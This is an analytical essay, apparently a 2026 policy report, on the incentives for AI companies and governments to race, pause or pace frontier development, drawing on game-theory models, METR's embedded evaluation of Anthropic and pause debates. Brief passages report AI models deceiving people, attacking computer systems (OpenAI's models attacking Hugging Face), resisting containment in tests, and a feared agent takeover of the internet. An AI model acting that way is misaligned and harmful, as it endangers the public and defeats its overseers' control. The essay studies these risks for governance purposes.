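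The speed of detection matters because a firm can break the agreed date to check on its rival. It keeps developing and plans to stop once it sees that the other has stopped. When detection is slow, checking means years of needless danger, so a firm that trusts its rival a little would rather stop on the date. With faster detection, checking adds little danger, so both firms keep developing while they wait for the other to stop, and neither does. Only when detection is faster still is a firm better off stopping first and waiting for its rival to notice.

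In this example, faster detection does harm only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. If the hazard is 60% a year instead of 100%, the range rises to between about 34% and 42%, and a government or company could easily have that much doubt about a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing how advanced each side is can make a close race more dangerous. Here the harm comes from the seemingly reassuring news that a rival has stopped.

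When trust is above the thresholds, two firms that are both willing to stop will usually do so. If each believes there is a 50% chance that the other is willing, and the delay averages a year, the chance that they race forever is at most about 1.5%. But if each firm really does have a 50% chance of being willing, independently of the other, both are willing only a quarter of the time. In the other cases, at least one firm continues until disaster strikes.

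A rival that never stops, which Fudenberg and Koh call "crazy", may be rational. With the profit rates in the example, a firm that honestly put the hazard at 40% a year would see no reason to stop, even if the true figure were 100%. Trusting a rival therefore means trusting its judgment of the danger as well as its good faith. Two companies that measure danger differently could both promise to stop "when it becomes too dangerous" and still disagree about when that is.

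Existing AI may also remain dangerous after firms stop development. In that case, only the growth of the danger restrains them. With a 50% gain from development and a 10% discount rate, firms that already face a hazard of 10% a year stop if development is adding at least 10 percentage points a year to it. At a hazard of 100% a year, development would have to be adding at least 55 points a year, because firms that expect a disaster soon have little future profit to protect.

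### Slowing down while safety research catches up

Companies can slow down without stopping, and can speed up again later. Fudenberg and Koh examine this case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and add a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a steady rate, more slowly than AI can advance at full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below it. Pacing means letting AI advance only as fast as the threshold rises.

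Whether pacing lasts depends on the hazard above the threshold. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits then grow 5 percentage points more per year than if both pace. If the hazard is below 5% a year, both firms prefer to race, and neither will pace for long.

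Between 5% and 10%, both firms would be better off pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down alone loses ground to a rival that never does. Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because even a leader whose rival always races does better by waiting at the threshold and avoiding danger until the rival catches up.

Faster safety research lowers both limits. If safety research advances at 80% of full speed, they fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, because firms give up less progress by pacing. But if the hazard starts near zero and grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety research comes to full speed.

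Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to use part of its lead for safety and remain in front. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, the leader gives up its whole lead. It waits while the firm behind develops at full speed, and the two pace together only once they are level. A leader that insisted on keeping its lead would give the other firm less reason to cooperate.

Firms can also start slowing down too late. If AI is already beyond the threshold, the danger continues during a pause until safety research catches up. With a hazard of 8% and a discount rate of 15%, two firms that are level in the race gain from pausing only if catching up takes less than about 2.3 years. If it takes longer, they do better by continuing to race, even though they would have paced at the threshold.

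### Capabilities hidden until release

A company can use a new model internally before anyone outside knows how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between development and release, when the model starts to earn profits and create danger. If the lag is two years, a firm that secretly switches from half speed to full speed gains a lead equal to one year of full-speed development before its rival can respond. The rival can then race too, but the lead remains. If the lag is long enough, switching secretly is worthwhile even though it starts a race.

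Table 20. When pacing can last if safety advances at half of full speed

| Yearly hazard above the safety threshold | What can last if each firm sees the other's newest models | Longest release lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | None |
| 5.5% | Racing or pacing | 1.0 years |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 2.1 years |
| 8% | Racing or pacing | 8.2 years |
| 12% | Pacing | Any |

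Companies usually keep a model to themselves for less time than these lags, so secrecy would make pacing fail only near the bottom of the middle range. But the example assumes modest growth, and if all its yearly rates were ten times as high, the limit would shrink from 2.1 years to about eleven weeks. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, so the shorter limit may be more relevant to AI companies. An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release.

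### Why a laboratory speeds up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) breaks the incentive to race into parts. It does this for three companies during a "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models until it surpasses human scientists in every field. The main inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. These inputs illustrate how the incentives work and are not measurements of any company.

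Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, so Gan asks how much danger an extra month of delay has to remove before a company will accept it. If one rule set the pace for all three, the month would have to lower the cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, to make up for receiving profits later. A racing company requires 8.3 points. The 8.3 points consist of:

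- 0.25 points for the later profits.
- 0.5 points because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, while the other two bear the rest.
- 7.5 points because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the market.

Table 21. Gan's three companies under different incentives

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
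| All race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early brings no market advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing creates more risk than a common rule would, partly because companies compete for the market and partly because they don't count all the danger they impose on others. Removing the competition first closes 91% of this gap in risk, but removing it when each company already counts all the danger it adds closes only 39%. The average is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the average falls to 44%, and the uncounted danger to others becomes the larger cause of the gap.

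The contest plays a large role partly because Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and then made the contest strong enough to produce that result. The calculation shows that impatience and uncounted danger cannot explain such a fast race by themselves, but not that real companies are this eager to beat each other.

Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. If only one company kept the pledge, the others would cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%. This is much less hopeful than the results on pacing, mainly because Gan's companies each choose one research share for the whole takeoff, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. Real companies can respond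 too, so a pledge might do better than Gan expects if they could see each other's speed.

Safety audits would not have the same effect as a limit on speed. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits but does not address how fast they develop AI. If every company in Gan's example raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the racing companies would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54%. It would be 4% if the companies used the same share for safety and kept to a common pace.

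If the companies published every capability discovery immediately, they would slow to the pace they would choose together, even without a limit on speed. None could get ahead, and each company's research would move all of them closer to danger, so each would consider the whole danger when deciding how fast to go. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

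### What outsiders can verify

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, to study how quickly the company was improving its models. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training.

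They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

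METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives these conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The details that would best convince a rival of Anthropic's speed might also help the rival go faster, which is an obstacle to mutual restraint. Gan's result on publication favors disclosure, but only if every company publishes everything at once. A company that published alone would give up its advantage and get nothing in return, so Anthropic's redactions make sense in a race even if all the companies would be safer with full disclosure.

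METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. A rival would then learn METR's conclusion and how much it rests on hidden evidence, but would have to trust METR's judgment. That may be enough between American companies that already respect METR, but it would be harder to expect such trust from a Chinese government that had no part in choosing the evaluator.

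The estimate is also too rough to reveal a modest change of pace. If Anthropic slowed from twice its earlier rate to 1.4 times, the new figure would still lie within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. An evaluator with this kind of access would probably notice if a company stopped training large models, since it can see how the company uses its computing power. But pacing depends on establishing whether a company is keeping to half speed, which is much harder.

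A company's own summary is not a good substitute either. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public statement is consistent with that figure, but a rival reading it could easily have imagined a much lower one.

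METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So a company and an evaluator who had seen the same private data could still disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed. An agreement to slow down at such a threshold would need either someone to settle these disagreements or a threshold that is easier to judge.

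Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the skills that matter most to AI research. Those same skills could let a small lead grow quickly.

Without a company's cooperation, outsiders can test its released models and see its large data centres, but they can't see its training runs or unreleased models. An invited evaluator can see much of this hidden work, but depends on the company to show it everything.

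Many employees of leading AI companies think the tools for pacing AI development still have to be built. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build these tools. Fortune (2026) reported that the statement did not ask any company to slow down yet.

### Rivals unlike the firms in the models

The results on stopping and pacing apply to two firms with the same technology, profits and knowledge of the danger. Trust is harder with more rivals because a firm has to trust all of them at once. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that if a second developer adds danger of its own, a firm that stops first could even encourage the others to keep racing, because its stopping makes the race safer for them.

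The firms in these models also care only about profits, so a disaster matters to them only because they would lose future income. Leaders who also cared about the people it would kill should stop sooner. Hassabis and Amodei say they do care, which is a reason to expect more restraint between their companies than the models predict.

Governments may find it harder than these firms to slow down without an enforcer. A firm that falls behind loses some of its profits, but never as much as it would lose in a disaster. A government that fears conquest may think falling behind is as bad as a disaster, which gives it little reason to risk stopping first. It would also find it harder to check whether its rival had stopped. METR worked at Anthropic with the company's permission, but the American government would need China's permission, or very good spies, to learn as much about a Chinese developer.

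## Whether one company or country should slow down first

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, one firm can end a race by stopping first if its rival notices soon enough and the two trust each other. In the autumn of 2026, people who thought AI was advancing too fast argued about whether a real company or country should try this. They were debating four different proposals:

- Stop alone, whatever the others do.
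- Stop alone, but resume if the others don't follow.
- Slow down together, under an agreement or a law.
- Keep going, and prepare to spend a lead on safety near the end.

People often argue against one kind of pause with an objection to another kind. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter suggests that the United States and China both stop training new models. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. The supporter would rather discuss whether China would refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat.

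### Alexander's case against stopping unconditionally

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, attacked the first proposal, which he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), in his October 2026 essay *Against SURA*. His definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), requires companies that take the danger seriously to stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. It also requires their worried employees to quit, including those who work on safety, and worried countries to restrict AI whether or not others do. Alexander complains that this leaves no plan for what happens if the race goes on.

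His first choice, Plan A, is a pause that everyone agrees to. He doubts that it will happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C, which Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, the careful companies widen their lead now. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it just before the careless companies catch up. A careful company that stopped today would give up its part in this plan.

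Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, sides with Alexander. Decker argues that monitoring and delays are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to sustain them. Decker expects that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, which would be a reason to save the lead for later.

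Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well fail and that a fallback is needed, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks the two plans conflict less than Alexander says, because much of what helps one also helps the other. He also argues that the world should prepare for both, but that each person or group need not.

Buterin objects that Plan C amounts to accelerating. He judges a plan by what would happen if everyone adopted it, and every company that considers itself careful could adopt this one. Each would then race to keep the others from winning. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that a pause among the careful companies is his second choice, after a pause by everyone. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to arrange one.

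Plan C also requires a lead long enough to be useful. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to be less than a month ahead when it would need to use its lead. That would leave little time for new safety research, even if every careful company kept its word.

### Irving's conditional pause

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argued against the weakest version of a pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends the second proposal, in which a leading company would announce that it had stopped all its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The company would move staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. It would resume training if others didn't pause in response.

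A pause is easier to design when one company acts alone, because it can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects without first negotiating a definition that suits every competitor. The company can then work with other companies and governments to make the definition stricter and easier for them to adopt.

Irving doesn't think it would be easier to get a company to agree to a conditional pause than to an unconditional one, even though a conditional pause asks the company to risk less. The company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. If a rival delayed one training run but kept hiring researchers, executives who wanted to resume could call this a refusal to pause, and those who wanted to stay paused could call it a first step.

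### How likely rivals must be to follow

A pause is worth trying if the chance that others follow is large enough to justify what the company loses if they don't. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, considers a company that thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. The reader concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet for that company.

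Whether slowing down first reduces the risk depends on what the competitor does next. Suppose two companies are equally likely to finish first, and the chance of disaster is 20% if the more careful one does and 40% if the other does. If both race, the overall chance of disaster is 30%. If the careful company stops for good and the other carries on, it is 40%. If both pause and use the time well, suppose it falls to 5%. If the careful company pauses, the other doesn't follow, and the careful company resumes, the lost time might lower its chance of finishing first from 50% to 40%, which would raise the overall risk to 32%.

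Table 22. How likely the rival must be to follow before stopping is safer than racing

| | Careful company's risk is 20% | Careful company can use its lead to cut its risk to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | 29% | 43% |
| Pause, and resume if the rival does not follow | 7% | 13% |
| The same, but misread the rival a quarter of the time | 18% | 30% |

In the last row, the company sometimes stays stopped while its rival races, and sometimes resumes even though its rival has also stopped, which restarts the race. This difficulty, which Irving raised, more than doubles the chance of success that a conditional pause needs, but that chance is still much lower than the one a permanent stop needs.

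The second column represents Alexander's hope that a careful winner could use its lead for safety. If a failed pause used up that lead, the 13% figure would rise to 26%. So Alexander's argument is strong against a permanent stop but weaker against a short, conditional one, unless the lead is both valuable and easy to lose. CA23's estimate that the lead is less than a month suggests there may be little to protect.

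A careful company that falls behind may also lose less influence than it fears. Amodei writes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

There is little evidence on how likely a rival is to follow. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players often answered a safe move with a safe one, but the stakes were a few pounds. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and Anthropic delayed a training run that autumn. But OpenAI was reacting to its own accident, and Anthropic said its delay wasn't a response to any incident, so neither case shows one company following another.

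### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that companies slow down together. He thinks a pause made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares research on those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

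He is also more worried about the near future than Decker is. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei's first step is for each leading company to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. They would check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and has since begun it. Outside evaluators can make a competitor less afraid that Anthropic is racing in secret, but they don't make racing less profitable for the competitor. That reassurance could be enough to get the competitor to slow down in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

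In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This could change each company's choice, since a company that slowed down would know that its main competitors had slowed down too. But the agreement needs a penalty for cheating, and Amodei says parts of it need government support.

The third step, which is mostly a wish, is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls that hold China back, so China would have to slow down while it was behind. China would face a lower risk of a shared disaster but give up its chance to catch up. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh studied, by contrast, the leader waits until the other firm has caught up.

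### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay turned the second step into an outline for an American law. The principles, several of which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes and answers for the AI Futures Project, are:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
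- Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models, and the government can block a release or a training run that is too dangerous.
- Every leading company accepts embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
- The government paces the frontier by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

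Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

The power to block a model would change the comparison most directly for American companies, because a company could no longer count on using whatever it built. The speed limit would reduce the reward for reaching a capability early. Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. A lead would then grow more slowly, but it wouldn't disappear, because the company behind would have to wait too.

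Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. The AI Futures Project estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. It would delay AI able to do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The project gives both figures as medians with a lot of uncertainty.

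Lifland would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than wait for models to reach dangerous thresholds. Computing power is easier to count, whereas METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed one of the company's thresholds.

### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026)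 reports that it also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is a little too low. The two judgments differ partly because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks.

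One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and planned to spend the pause refining them. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them report how it used its computing power before and during the pause.

Even a genuine delay of this kind differs from the pause Irving wants. Anthropic planned to start in January whatever its competitors did, so a competitor could not extend the delay by matching it. Rivals can see from the announcement that Anthropic will give up some speed for safety, but Anthropic offers them nothing in return for doing the same. It could change that by promising to delay further for each competitor that accepted a comparable delay.

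Six days earlier, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) had reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

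Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it wouldn't slow the race if the models were still used to help design their successors. Keeping models internal would also make restraint harder for a rival to see.

### Rivals, the White House and the charge of self-interest

Amodei's competitors did not reject the idea of slowing down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published days after Amodei's September essay, describes sudden alarm among the heads of rival companies but warns that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. In August, OpenAI was already describing its own safety measures as pacing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would probably support a pause if every company and country joined. These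 statements fit a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to slow down if the others do, but a company that planned to keep racing could make them too.

President Trump said in September that he wanted to keep America's lead, but on the 29th he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

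Amodei says the Accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It sets fixed dates, so outsiders can check in January whether all six companies have hired an auditor. But the commitments are voluntary and none of them limits the speed of development, so a signatory can meet every deadline and still do better by racing. The auditors would help a later agreement on speed if they could tell each company what the others were doing.

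Some critics suspect that the leading AI companies want to slow the race because they are ahead. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation published in EconoTimes, asks whether the call to slow down is a safety pause or a "strategic retreat". Amodei himself recommends coordinated pacing to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

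A common speed limit would tend to preserve the existing order. Audits also cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic or Google. A company in fourth place therefore has a reason to refuse terms that the leader finds fair. This doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, since the same rules would let the government block Anthropic's own models. A rule could meet the smaller company's objection by applying the longest waiting periods to the most capable models, which would let others catch up to the frontier but not push past it.

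### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, such as an agreement to produce less. A company that independently decides to stop makes no agreement. Irving's version is harder to classify because the company tells its competitors, "we will stay stopped if you stop." The Federal Trade Commission has treated a public invitation to collude as unlawful even when no competitor accepted it, and this offer might look like such an invitation. The condition reduces what the company loses by pausing, but it also increases the legal risk.

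Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to coordinate a pause. In each, a developer pauses some research when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause related work until they have suitable safeguards. Developers could do this voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, use the same auditor, or be required to by law. Alaga and Schuett name antitrust as an important obstacle. This obstacle is most serious for a direct agreement between competitors and least serious for a law, since a company that obeys a legal limit is not conspiring with anyone.

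Companies that want to agree on speed need Congress to exempt them from antitrust law or to set the limit itself. A White House ceremony would not be enough. In 1940, in a case against Socony-Vacuum and other oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval would not have made a scheme to raise prices legal. Antitrust law is a real obstacle, but it is easier to remove than conflicting interests, because the government that enforces the law can also change it.

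### Developers outside an agreement

The makers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would be hard to bring into an agreement. An embedded evaluator can watch a developer before it releases a model, but nobody can reliably recall the model once people have copied it. The best open models are Chinese, and their makers did not sign anything at the White House. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a longer American slowdown could put a Chinese company in the lead.

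How quickly outsiders catch up depends partly on what the leaders release. Many developers use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. When the leaders release nothing new, these developers eventually run out of stronger models to learn from. If a follower then advanced at 60% of its usual speed, a leader that paused for a year would lose about seven months of its lead instead of twelve. Decker rightly warns that trailing companies would gain ground, but may overstate how fast.

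Buterin says outsiders might not want to join because people who think AI will be as important as the industrial revolution may not accept a small group in one country deciding who gets to use it. He sympathises with open developers in China and elsewhere, and finds it hard to take seriously the charge that they are "distillation attackers". An agreement that offered them access to safe advanced models would give them some reason to stay behind. A threat to cut off their chips would slow them down but also confirm their fear of dependence.

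### Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei praised the announcement. In a crisis, such a channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But it doesn't make racing less attractive, and neither government would learn from it about a project that hasn't yet had an incident.

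Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the countries should keep AI under human control. Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Without written terms, neither government can check whether the other is complying, so the talks have so far done more to change the tone between the governments than their incentives.

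In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If they are right, the remaining problem is how to begin. Lifland proposes a national version of Irving's conditional pause, in which the United States would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

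Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, far longer than America's lead over China. On that view, America cannot solve the problem just by slowing down until its lead is gone, and should use the lead to get an agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. If a year or two of careful work is enough, a country with a lead of 6 to 12 months has much more reason to protect it.

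A country would find a conditional pause harder to manage than a company would. If America had a lead of 6 to 12 months and China kept going at full speed, a three-month pause would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. Three months is also very little time for two governments to agree on what counts as pausing and how to inspect it. America could limit this loss by starting with a shorter or narrower pause, such as a halt to the largest training runs, and by telling China in advance which response would lead America to extend it.
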